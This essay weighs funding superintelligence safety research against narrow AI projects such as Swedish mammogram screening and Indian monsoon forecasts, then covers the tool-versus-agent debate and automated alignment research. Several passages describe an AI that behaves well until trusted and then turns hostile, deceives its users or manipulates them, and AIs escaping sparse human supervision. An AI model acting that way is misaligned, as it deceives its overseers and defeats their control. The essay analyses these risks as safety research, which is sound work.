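Safety research also has more feedback now than in 2012. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that much of the work had become concrete and measurable. For example, researchers can train a model to deceive people and then test whether their methods detect the deception. (Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, and his wife is its president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in the company.) The final step may still lack feedback. In the same interview, he suggested that the best strategy for a hostile AI might be to do nothing wrong until people had put it in charge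 of almost everything. In that case, people could learn very little from its good behaviour.

### Three meanings of "no real chance"

Someone who says that safety research has no real chance could mean any of three things:

- The chance is so small that the research has a low expected value, even with so much at stake.
- A chance below some threshold should count as zero, however much is at stake.
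- People know too little to tell whether their work would help or do harm.

Those who think the expected value is low accept Bostrom's method but dispute its inputs. They need estimates of the project's chance of success and of the stakes, as well as a better use for the money. The table below shows how much humanity's chance of survival would have to rise to be worth as much as a narrow AI project, depending on whose lives count.

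| Lives the narrow project saves on average | If only the 8 billion people alive today count | If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10 billion |

One critic on LessWrong put the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in a successful Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Suppose that funding him adds exactly a one-in-a-billion chance of success and does nothing else. If only people now alive count, this would save eight expected lives, fewer than even the smallest project in the table. With Bostrom's figure for future lives, it would save ten million, more than any project in the table. The same estimate can therefore support either choice, so anyone who dismisses safety research because of the low odds has to defend a view about future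 people as well as the odds themselves. Thorstad's lower estimates of the future's value would support their case.

The threshold view doesn't need such a comparison, but it does need a rule for ignoring very small chances, a reason for setting the cutoff where it does, and evidence that safety research falls below it. It also has to specify whether the cutoff applies to each person's chance of making a difference or to the group's. Suppose the cutoff is one in 100,000, and 10,000 researchers each raise humanity's chance of survival by one in a million. If the cutoff applies to each person, every one of them should stop, even though together they raise that chance by one percentage point. Few people think it is a mistake to wear a seat belt on a short drive, though the chance of death it guards against is also well below one in 100,000.

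Karnofsky came close to the threshold view when he called the "infinitesimal chance" argument for funding the Institute a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of a vast payoff determines the choice. But he did not propose a cutoff, and his own figures would fall below a cutoff only if it were very high or if other obstacles reduced the chance much further. Whether such a rule is defensible is a question for decision theory.

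Amodei's worry about the bomb is an example of being unable to tell whether work will help or harm. This concern can apply even when the work has a large chance of making a difference. Suppose a research programme has a 5% chance of preventing extinction and a 5% chance of causing it. Its possible effects are enormous, but its expected effect on survival is zero.

A small difference between the two chances upsets that balance. If the chance of helping is 5.1% and the chance of harming is 4.9%, the difference of 0.2 percentage points amounts to 16 million expected lives out of the 8 billion at stake. The argument therefore works only if people have no reason to think either outcome more likely, or if they can't trust their reasons enough to act on them.

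In the 2012 exchange, the Oxford researcher thought that getting AI developers to admit there might be safety issues was over 90% of the battle. His critic replied that if developers also heard that they could deal with these issues by following guidelines for Oracles, they might think the problem was solved and carry on, which could be worse than if they had never noticed it. Both effects are plausible, and it is hard to say which is larger without knowledge of actual developers.

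Baez rejected the calculation itself, as he had after interviewing Yudkowsky. As a further reason, he told GiveWell in March 2012 that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes agents have far more computing power than real ones do (GiveWell 2012). This is a fair criticism of false precision, but he still ranked climate change and resource shortages as more pressing than AI safety.

If people can't tell whether work on superintelligence safety helps or harms, a narrow AI project that detects tumours has an advantage. Its effect on human survival may be just as unclear, but its makers can count the tumours it finds. Someone who leaves both unknown effects out of the comparison will see a benefit only from the narrow project. The weakness of this argument is that ignorance can also be a reason for more research, since people who don't know which actions would help have much to gain from finding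 out. Karnofsky told Tallinn that he saw value in discussing such questions, but that the Institute was focusing on "a particularly unhelpful subset".

He also believed that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, but that if it did affect the risk of human extinction, it would increase it. That belief gives a donor a reason to withhold money from the Institute, but it doesn't make the goal irrelevant. If some research could cause human extinction, preventing or redirecting it may be worth a great deal of effort, and doing so is also work on superintelligence safety.

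### The inference and the factual premise

The argument for ignoring safety research rests on the factual premise that no available action gives superintelligence safety a real chance of success. The inference is that the goal's importance is therefore irrelevant.

The inference from "this project has no real chance" to "we should ignore it" is plainly valid if "no real chance" means that working on the project makes no difference. If it means only a small chance, the inference needs support from an expected-value comparison or a rule about thresholds. People can test such a rule without knowing anything about AI, by asking whether following it would be sensible in cases involving seat belts, elections and groups of researchers. If it wouldn't be, the rule is a bad one even if safety research turns out to be hopeless.

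The factual premise needs evidence about what researchers have achieved, whether developers use it and how the risk would change without their work. Thought experiments can't supply this evidence, and neither can estimates of how likely the danger is. According to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky found that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute expected to show that their main scenarios had a fairly high probability, sometimes "at least 1%" or "at least 10%". But even if the chance that a dangerous superintelligence arrives is 10%, the chance that a particular grant makes it safe could be thousands of times smaller.

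A person can believe that a project with an infinitesimal chance of success should be ignored, and still come to support a project they once dismissed, if they change their mind about its chances. By 2016 Karnofsky had gone from sceptic to advocate of work on AI risk. He no longer believed that some community of experts had strong unpublished reasons to dismiss the problem, and he had become more hopeful about speculative projects in general. Neither change required him to accept that an infinitesimal chance of success is enough to justify a project.

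## The case for near-term narrow AI projects

Narrow AI projects are attractive because donors can find out whether they work. Doctors can compare a program's readings of scans with the cancers that patients later develop, and a farmer knows by July whether the rains came on the date an AI forecast predicted. If a tool fails, its makers usually learn this in time to fix it or stop. The people who benefit are alive now, so donors don't have to decide how much future generations count. They also don't need a theory of what future AI will be like.

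In 2013 a donor in Oxford's effective altruism community turned these advantages into a general argument against unproven causes. The donor accepted that the far future mattered most and that people could influence it, but doubted that they could do so reliably. Common sense has a poor record of picking social programmes that work. The Even Start Family Literacy Program, for instance, encouraged parents and children to read together, which sounds likely to help, but it had no effect on literacy. Calculations can also be wrong. One estimate put the cost of a year of healthy life from deworming at $3.41, but GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet, and the corrected figure was $326.43.

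The donor argued that if errors of that size persist in a field with trials and data, estimates about the far future could be much worse, because nobody gets feedback on them. People who fund far-future work don't know its odds of success. The donor chose charities with evidence behind them, except for projects that would teach people which causes work.

This is a good argument against trusting Bostrom's figures, but it doesn't show that speculative work does less good than proven work. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of 100 could be too low as well as too high. There is some reason to expect it to be too high, since people choose the causes that look best, and a cause can look best because someone has overestimated its value. But many of Bostrom's comparisons would still hold after a hundredfold correction.

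The argument also supports fewer narrow AI projects than it might seem to. The donor was recommending GiveWell's top charities, which already had evidence that they worked. A new AI tool has no such evidence, so anyone who funds it before its first trial is also backing an unproven cause, though they may know the result within a few years.

Some narrow AI tools benefit people only indirectly. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, helps patients only if researchers use its predictions to develop a treatment that gets through clinical trials. Biologists find it very useful, but it is much harder to say how many patients it has helped.

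### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial, one of the largest of a narrow AI tool, tested software for reading mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without the software. According to Lund University, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, and breast radiologists are in short supply. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

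The early results were encouraging. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening found 29% more cancers. But finding more cancers is not always good for patients, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused any harm. A better test is whether fewer women develop symptoms after being told that they are healthy. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

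| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, a difference of about 11 women in a trial of this size, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had set out to show only that AI was not much worse, which they defined beforehand as ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the software narrowly met that standard.

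The ICT&health headline goes further than this. Gommers and colleagues counted fewer large tumours among the interval cancers in the AI group (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). But they reported these counts only descriptively, without testing whether chance could explain the differences.

The best-established benefit of AI screening software is that it saves work. A health service can use it to screen about as well as before with far less of its radiologists' time, leaving them more time for other patients. This is worth a lot in Sweden, which has a screening programme, and much less in a country without one. It will take longer to establish whether the software also prevents deaths.

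### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers who rely on rain have to guess when the monsoon will start. Planting just after the rains begin usually gives them a longer growing season and a better harvest, but they can lose their seed if a dry spell follows. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) has long forecast when the monsoon will reach Kerala, in the far south, but that date is only weakly correlated with the start of the rains in the rest of the country.

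*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could predict the local start of the rains. The study ran six AI weather models and one conventional physics-based model on past seasons and compared each with the historical average date. Up to 15 days ahead, most of the models beat the average, by around two days in central India. Between 16 and 30 days ahead, most matched the average or did worse.

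GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, did worse than the other AI models at predicting the start of the Indian monsoon. It had a larger average error and more false alarms than the historical average in every period the researchers tested. Yet it is more accurate than physics-based forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures, according to the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). Developers usually train AI weather models to reduce errors across the whole globe over a few hours, which is a different task from recognising the end of one region's dry season. But this applies to the other models too, so it doesn't explain why GraphCast did worse.

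A farmer who acts on a false alarm can lose the crop, so it matters that the researchers discovered this before anyone sent GraphCast's predictions to farmers. They could not learn much more, because each place has only one monsoon onset a year, and the recent test period, 2019 to 2024, contains six. They added the seasons from 1965 to 1978, when weather data were poorer, and still had too few onsets to say which model was best.

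For the forecasts that farmers would actually receive, the team chose Google's NeuralGCM and AIFS, a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, describe how they combined the two with a statistical model of what farmers already know. At about 18 degrees north, historical dates give a 9% chance that the rains begin in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who is still waiting on 26 June can rule out all the earlier dates. The rains start later than this in about 21.4% of years (a figure implied by the researchers' results), so the chance for the coming week is

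0.09 ÷ 0.214 ≈ 0.42, or 42%.

A forecast is useful to this farmer only if it improves on the 42%. The AI models could not do so on their own more than a week ahead. The combined system gives an AI prediction of rain more weight at times of year when the rains usually last, and less when a dry spell is likely to follow. On data from 2000 to 2024, its one-week forecasts had about 15% less error than the farmer's own expectations. The advantage shrank for longer forecasts but lasted up to four weeks ahead.

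In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent the system's forecasts by text message to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early. It then stalled for more than two weeks, as the system had predicted. The Innovation Commission says farmers had no other warning of the pause. This is an impressive result, but it covers only one season. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had begun before the first message went out.

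### Whether the forecasts help farmers

A correct forecast does no good if farmers ignore it. According to India's Press Information Bureau, between 31% and 52% of the farmers surveyed changed when they sowed or how they prepared their land. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that call centres surveyed the farmers by telephone in two states after the forecasts had gone out. Farmers change their plans every year, so the survey cannot show how many would have made the same changes without a forecast.

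Better evidence comes from a trial in 250 villages in the southern state of Telangana. Researchers randomly gave some villages an early monsoon forecast, others insurance, and the rest neither. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and was not the one the ministry sent in 2025. *The value of forecasts* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the trial forecast changed what farmers believed and did, and made them better off overall.

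It did so in different ways for different people. The forecast was for an average season, which about a third of the farmers already expected. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, describe what happened to the others:

- Farmers who had been too optimistic cultivated 22% less land and bought 30% less fertiliser. Their harvests and farm profits fell, but more of them ran other businesses. They halved their debts, and their net savings rose by over $560, which was more than a tenth of their income.
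- Farmers who had been too pessimistic cultivated 15% more land and spent about a third more before the harvest. They produced 22% more, but on average their profits did not change much.

People can exaggerate benefits even when those benefits can be measured. The University of Chicago, where several of these researchers work, says on its website that early forecasts "nearly doubled" farmers' annual incomes. If this refers to the Telangana trial, the summary of results contains no income gain close to that size.

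The trial also shows that choosing what to measure can be difficult. Someone who looked only at harvests would conclude that the forecast had harmed the optimistic farmers, when it had probably saved them from a bad investment. Aitken and colleagues argue that profits in a single season can't show whether a forecast was worth having, because a cautious farmer may sensibly accept a lower expected profit to reduce the chance of ruin. They prefer to test whether farmers change their decisions. That is easier to measure, but it assumes that farmers understood the forecast, and it doesn't tell a donor how much they gained.

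### Chatbots for farmers

Indian farmers can also ask chatbots their own questions. By December 2025 the government's Kisan e-Mitra had answered more than 9.3 million queries and was handling over 8,000 a day in 11 languages, according to the Press Information Bureau. FarmerChat, an advisory app from the nonprofit Digital Green, has more than two million users.

These numbers measure how much farmers use the chatbots, not whether the answers were right or whether anyone harvested more as a result. A chatbot is also harder to test than a forecast. Researchers can compare a predicted date with the actual one, but farmers may ask a chatbot about anything from fertiliser to insurance claims, and a wrong answer about pesticide is much more serious than a wrong answer about an application form. A donor who chooses narrow AI because its benefits are proven should want more evidence than usage figures.

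### What a dollar buys

The Innovation Commission estimates that India's 2025 weather forecasts cost roughly $1 million in total, or about $0.027 per farmer. Four randomised trials of weather information found gains of $5 to $141 per farmer. Dividing those gains by the cost per farmer gives a benefit of about $185 to $5,200 for every dollar spent. The Commission claims that many investments in this field probably return more than 100 to 1. The Commission's secretariat belongs to a University of Chicago laboratory that helped run the programme, which is a reason for donors to treat its estimates with some caution.

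The larger problem is that none of those trials tested the 2025 messages. The closest match is a trial of a phone service in the Indian state of Odisha, which found an average gain of $4.50 to $13 per farmer. But that service provided farming advice as well as weather information, and a single kind of forecast, sent by text, is likely to achieve less. In a trial in Maharashtra, text messages with weather and market information had no effect on behaviour, possibly because farmers were getting up to a hundred a month.

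The table below starts from the Odisha figures and makes these deductions. The percentages in the third and sixth rows are guesses.

| | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per farmer in Odisha | $4.50 | $13 |
| Share of areas that got a forecast before the rains | 75% | 75% |
| Share of the Odisha gain that a text about the monsoon provides | 10% | 50% |
| Gain per farmer from the 2025 forecasts | $0.34 | $4.88 |
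| Gain per dollar at $0.027 per farmer | $12.50 | $181 |
| Chance that nobody else would have sent similar forecasts in 2025 | 50% | 90% |
| Gain per dollar that the programme itself caused | $6.25 | $163 |

GiveWell usually compares programmes with giving cash to very poor households, and in recent years it has looked for ones that do roughly eight to ten times as much good per dollar. Indian farmers are generally better off than the people who receive such cash, so an extra dollar helps them less. If it does half as much good, the forecasts were about 3 times as good as cash on the cautious figures, which is below GiveWell's standard, and 80 times as good on the generous ones, which is well above it.

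Most of that gap comes from one guess, the share of the Odisha gain that a text message provides. With the other cautious figures unchanged, that share would have to be about a third for the forecasts to be ten times as good as cash. The ministry could measure it by sending the messages to some randomly chosen districts a year later than others. Narrow AI projects have the advantage that they can be tested this way, while nobody can run such an experiment on the value of preventing extinction, but the uncertainty in this case is still large.

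The calculation also measures the average value of money already spent in India, while a new donor's money would have to go elsewhere. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit arm of the company behind ChatGPT, announced $60 million over three years for forecasts to 100 million farmers in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) covers crop diseases and extreme heat as well as the monsoon. The budget comes to $0.60 per farmer, or $0.20 a year if every farmer gets forecasts for all three years. That is seven times the Indian cost. If each farmer gained only as much as in the table, the generous estimate would fall from about 80 times as good as cash to 11 times, and the cautious one to less than half as good as cash. The wider range of forecasts will have to provide larger gains to make up for the higher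 cost.

### What others would have done anyway

The 50% and 90% in the table reflect a difficult judgement about what governments and companies would have done without the programme. Companies and public institutions had already done the most expensive part. Google and the European weather centre built their models for other purposes and let anyone use them.

Private firms have much less reason to send the results to poor farmers. A farmer who pays for a forecast can tell the whole village, so few farmers will pay as much as the forecast is worth to everyone there. The Innovation Commission therefore argues that governments and charities should provide forecasts for free. The argument is sound. Investors will probably fund narrow AI that people would happily pay for, so donations do more good where the benefits spread to people who don't pay.

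But when governments step in, a donor's contribution shrinks again. India's agriculture ministry paid to send out the forecasts in a 2024 pilot, while outside organisations provided expertise, according to Precision Development (PxD), one of those organisations. Agri Times reported that, after the 2025 season, the government planned to do the work itself and add models from its own institutes. In May 2026 IMD launched its own AI system (Mukherjee 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). Every Wednesday it forecasts the monsoon's progress up to four weeks ahead for 3,196 blocks, which are local districts within Indian states.

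This could mean that the government would soon have done the work anyway and the outsiders brought it forward by one season. Or their demonstration may have persuaded the government to act, in which case they also deserve some of the credit for every later season. The table covers only the 2025 season, so it would underestimate the effect of a programme that changed government policy. Either way, a donor who paid for the same forecasts in India now would add very little.

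Donors still have room to improve weather forecasting, though not through every kind of project. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes how farmers fared when the monsoon reached Kerala nine days after the date IMD had predicted, 26 May. That onset forecast is separate from the new block-level ones. An older review, Rethink Priorities' *Better Weather Forecasting*, estimated that a small sample of organisations was spending about $300 million a year on improving forecasts. It concluded that paying for more weather observations would not be cost-effective but that other projects might be.

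The deduction is larger for breast screening, because hospitals short of radiologists have good reason to buy software that saves 44% of the reading, and companies have good reason to sell it to them. A donor who helped develop another such program would probably change very little. Independent testing is a better opportunity, because a company could lose sales if a trial goes badly. Public bodies and cancer charities paid for MASAI, and without their funding hospitals might have had to rely on the sellers' own claims.

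### When a general model does the narrow job

In 2011, when Karnofsky proposed speech recognition and translation as products for the Singularity Institute, each needed its own system. By 2026, a single general-purpose model could do both, and could also write software and answer a farmer's questions about blight. Many of the benefits people once expected from narrow AI now come from companies trying to build AGI.

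So a narrow use no longer implies a narrow system, and a donor has to check what a project runs on. The cases above divide like this:

| Use | System behind it | Does funding it advance general AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | A program for scoring mammograms | Hardly at all |
| Monsoon forecasts | Two weather models and a statistical formula | Hardly at all |
| GraphCast's monsoon predictions | A weather model | Hardly at all |
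| Chatbots for farmers | Usually a general-purpose language model | Slightly, through fees and data |

The weather models NeuralGCM and AIFS are not narrow in every sense. They are general within their own subject, since nobody trained them specifically to predict when Indian farmers should plant. But a better weather model still cannot write code or make plans, and some of these models can run on a desktop computer, so improving them does not bring anyone closer to a superintelligence.

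A chatbot is different because its makers usually pay an AI company to use its model, and users' questions can help the company improve it. The payments are small. Even the full $60 million of the OpenAI Foundation's grants would be less than 0.3% of the $23 billion that investors put into new AI laboratories in two years, and most of the grant money will pay for forecasting research, advice and delivery. Someone who fears superintelligence has little reason to object to a farm chatbot on these grounds, but might reasonably refuse to fund research that improves the underlying model.

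Narrow projects are still needed because the benefits of general models don't reach everyone. Less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries, and 2.2 billion people are still offline, according to the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026). The Bank supports "small AI", its term for affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve a specific local problem. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building enormous all-purpose models, but that they have to adapt AI to local languages and institutions, not just import it. This adaptation is often unprofitable, so it is reasonable for donors to fund it.

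Progress in general models affects what a donor gets from a narrow project. If a charity spends two years building a translation program for one language, the next general model may translate better and make the program worthless. Local rainfall records, lists of farmers' phone numbers and messages worded with farmers' help will still be useful when the model changes.

General models also weaken the argument from proven results. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and reported its main outcome in 2026. That delay is acceptable for a mammography program that a hospital can keep using as tested. But a company may replace the model behind a chatbot several times in five years, and a trial of the old version would then be weak evidence about the one farmers are using.

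## The case for narrow tools that also help with safety

Some projects may serve both superintelligence safety and the goal of helping people soon, though the comparison so far has treated each dollar as going to only one of them. A program that finds security holes in hospital software is a narrow AI project that protects patients' records this year. If it also closes holes that a hostile AI would have used ten years from now, the same money has bought some superintelligence safety.

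A narrow AI project can therefore also be work on superintelligence safety, but only if the tool it builds reduces the danger. People have argued since 2011 about which tools do that and whether a very capable AI can be a tool at all.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky thought that even an AGI could work like Google Maps. He compared a tool with an agent by writing out the instructions each would follow. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data D. They differ in the second step:

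- A tool displays the result. It shows the user what A is, what would probably happen if someone did it, and which other actions scored well.
- An agent carries out A.

In Google Maps, A is a route and P might be a short journey time. A driver who dislikes the suggested route can ask for another. A self-driving car could make the same calculation and simply set off.

Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to change anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an ordinary error. He distinguished his idea from the Oracle AI that other researchers had discussed, which has goals and answers questions because its makers have confined it or designed it to want to answer.

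If the two steps are separate pieces of code, a programmer can replace the second. Karnofsky believed practically all modern software was built this way, so he argued that people should by default picture AGI as a "tool-AGI". He thought people could ask a tool-AGI to help them design a Friendly AI, inspect the tool's reasoning, and safely test any goals they were considering giving to an agent. Its help might make all earlier work on Friendliness moot, which mattered to donors. He also thought a tool would be much safer than the Friendly AI, whose launch he expected to end in catastrophe.

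Karnofsky anticipated several objections. He argued that a self-improving program could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a better tool, and that a program that needed more data could recommend collecting it. A team racing for power might launch an agent anyway, but he thought that people so reckless would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, and that the world would need security measures to stop them.

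That last answer is the weakest because it assumes that only reckless people would build agents. A company may build them to avoid losing customers to a competitor, and still welcome any safety method it can afford.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered later in 2012 that "just make suggestions" is easy to say and very hard to program. In his conversation with Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a tool-AGI as a loop that goes through every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. No program can check every action for hard problems. Even for the Rubik's Cube, mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A tool for harder problems would have to search selectively, so its answers would depend on how it searched as well as on P.

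Reporting the answer is difficult too. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people would have to trust the recommendation without being able to check it. If the designers scored the tool on how good the results were for its users, a false explanation that led to a good result would get a high score. If they scored it on how happy its users were, it might score highest by persuading them to take drugs.

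Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool-AGI would need much the same research and researchers as a safe agent. If he was right, earlier work on Friendliness would still matter. But it doesn't follow that tools are as dangerous as agents, since a person who has to approve each action will stop at least some disasters. The difficulties he described also shrink as the task gets narrower. For example, a tool that forecasts the monsoon only has to display a date, which doesn't require a theory of human values.

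He also disputed that tools were the default. Most software acts without anyone's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without input from the driver, and a trading program buys shares within microseconds. Programmers keep a person involved only when the person's advice is worth the delay.

### Why companies build agents

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, made the delay into an economic argument. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much anyone can speed up a process by improving only part of it:

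maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time taken by the part that stays the same

If a person's approval takes half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the trading speed. As the software improves, the person becomes the bottleneck, and a firm that removes the person will beat one that doesn't. People can also become a source of errors. At first, chess players who worked with programs played better than the programs alone, but from about 2007 their games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

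Gwern adds that customers want results and have little use for advice. Someone who asks for directions would rather get to their destination without having to drive. Agents may also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and run experiments to get more. At worst, an agent that has learned when acting is unhelpful can just display its answer, as a tool would.

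The LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents* describes another way the distinction between tools and agents can fail. When someone asks a tool AI for the best plan given their resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. The user can refuse, but then has to accept a worse plan.

By 2026, agents were in wide use, which was not obvious in advance. The first large language models answered questions on almost any subject and did nothing else, which was closer to Karnofsky's picture than to Yudkowsky's. Developers then connected them to web browsers and let them run code. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies do this because users want it. It also argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whether or not its developers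 want that. After reviewing cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

So Gwern was right about where the market would go, and Karnofsky was wrong about the default and about the two separate steps he expected. A language model consists of numbers adjusted by training, with no line of code where a developer could replace "execute" with "display". Developers can still decide what to connect it to. A model that can only send text to a person is a tool in practice, but only as long as its owner resists the pressure to connect it to something else.

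Narrow systems face the same pressure to become agents. The Swedish screening software was already more than a pure tool, since its risk scores determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. The monsoon forecasts have remained pure tools because only the farmer can plant the field. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, and in medicine they probably will. But relying on them to slow it would be rash for a superintelligence that could make its owner enormously rich.

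### Security instead of Friendliness

If companies are going to build agents anyway, people could try to make everything else harder to attack. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early ideas about digital money, argued that computer security was the only useful thing to study in this area. Good encryption resists every attacker, however intelligent, so nobody has to understand the attacker's goals. If all software were that secure, a hostile superintelligence could not break into any of it.

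Wei Dai, who wrote the popular encryption library Crypto++, once believed something similar, and it was a major reason he became interested in cryptography. In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012), he gives two reasons for changing his mind. Attackers have a large advantage over defenders in every field of security except cryptography. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, which were written specifically for security, had flaws that let attackers in.

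His other reason is that nobody can fully define security without talking about goals. Suppose a man lives in an impregnable fortress, and a hostile AI sends him a philosophical argument that is wrong but so convincing that he gives up his own aims and serves the AI's. Nobody has breached the fortress, yet it seems wrong to call him secure. Explaining why requires defining what it means to subvert a person's goals, which Wei Dai thought was nearly as hard as building a Friendly AI. Szabo replied that law was the other important thing to study, since millions of people had tested it against real conflicts of values over a thousand years.

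Wei Dai's reasons count against replacing research on AI goals with security work, but much less against including security as one project among several. Better computer security won't stop a superintelligence that can persuade people to let it in, but it might stop a weaker AI, or a thief who wants to steal a powerful one. It is harder for a donor to judge whether AI will change the balance between attack and defence. A program that finds software flaws helps defenders if they can fix the flaws before the software is released, but it helps attackers if old software stays in use for years.

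### Shulman's argument about speed

A more ambitious proposal is to have limited AIs do the safety research themselves. Carl Shulman argued for this in the 2013 LessWrong discussion *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* Another participant had said that AI would probably destroy humanity, but that if it didn't, there was perhaps a 50% chance that MIRI had made the difference. Shulman thought these views did not fit together. If 10 to 50 people could solve AI safety and build an AGI in less than 50 years, he wrote, then 100 to 500 AIs that were not much smarter than people, but ran 1,200 times faster, should be able to do it in less than a month:

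50 years ÷ 1,200 ≈ 0.042 years, or about 15 days.

This does not account for the larger number of workers. If ten times as many workers could also divide the job perfectly, they would need only a day and a half.

Shulman thought people could keep such AIs under control. Society restrains human criminals, and an AI's designers can also alter its desires, test copies of it and read its internal states. The AIs could also work on better controls, and each improvement would make it safer to use more capable AIs to develop the next.

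The argument counts against donating to a small research group in the hope that it will solve the whole problem. The more plausible it is that 50 people could solve it, the more plausible it is that AIs could later solve it much faster. The group's work would still matter if the AIs came too late or could not start without it.

Amdahl's law applies here too. Suppose 10% of the 50 years is spent waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up, such as experiments, new hardware or government decisions. Those five years remain, so the whole project takes five years and two weeks.

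Wei Dai objected that safety for a superintelligence is mostly a philosophical problem. He could easily imagine an AI that was very good at achieving goals but useless at questions about consciousness or the foundations of decision theory. Shulman suggested that AIs could predict what human philosophers would conclude. Wei Dai answered that an AI able to do that would probably already be strongly superintelligent in other fields, and therefore very dangerous.

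Shulman then broke the work into much smaller tasks, such as finding a proof that a computer could check, or predicting how useful a researcher would find a particular paper. Wei Dai pointed out that people would then be doing much of the work, so it was hard to see how the project could take only a month. Shulman replied that AIs could do long chains of small tasks and check one another, with people inspecting a random sample. But at 1,200 times human speed, each AI does 50 days of research for every hour a person spends checking. Wei Dai thought so little supervision was quite risky.

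He also worried that such AIs would be better at improving AI than at making it safe, because improving AI is a more technical problem. Unless everyone agreed to hold back, these AIs would bring superintelligence closer faster than they made it safe. And if countries cooperated that well, they could give human researchers as much time as they needed. Shulman agreed that this was the biggest challenge for his proposal. He noted that in past arms races the leader had usually been more than a month ahead, which might be long enough.

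### What automated researchers did in 2026

By 2026 researchers could test part of this disagreement. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether AI models, which were already helping to develop their successors, could help as much with alignment, the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a larger experiment.

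They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to disguised requests for harmful help. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to train it out of a small model. An agent would read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, propose a method, and write a short paper on it before seeing how well it worked. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and an evaluator scored the result.

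The score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 85% on a test would have closed 75% of the gap to 100% (0.45 ÷ 0.60). Each fault had three to five tests, and the evaluator combined their scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. A method therefore had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

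Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

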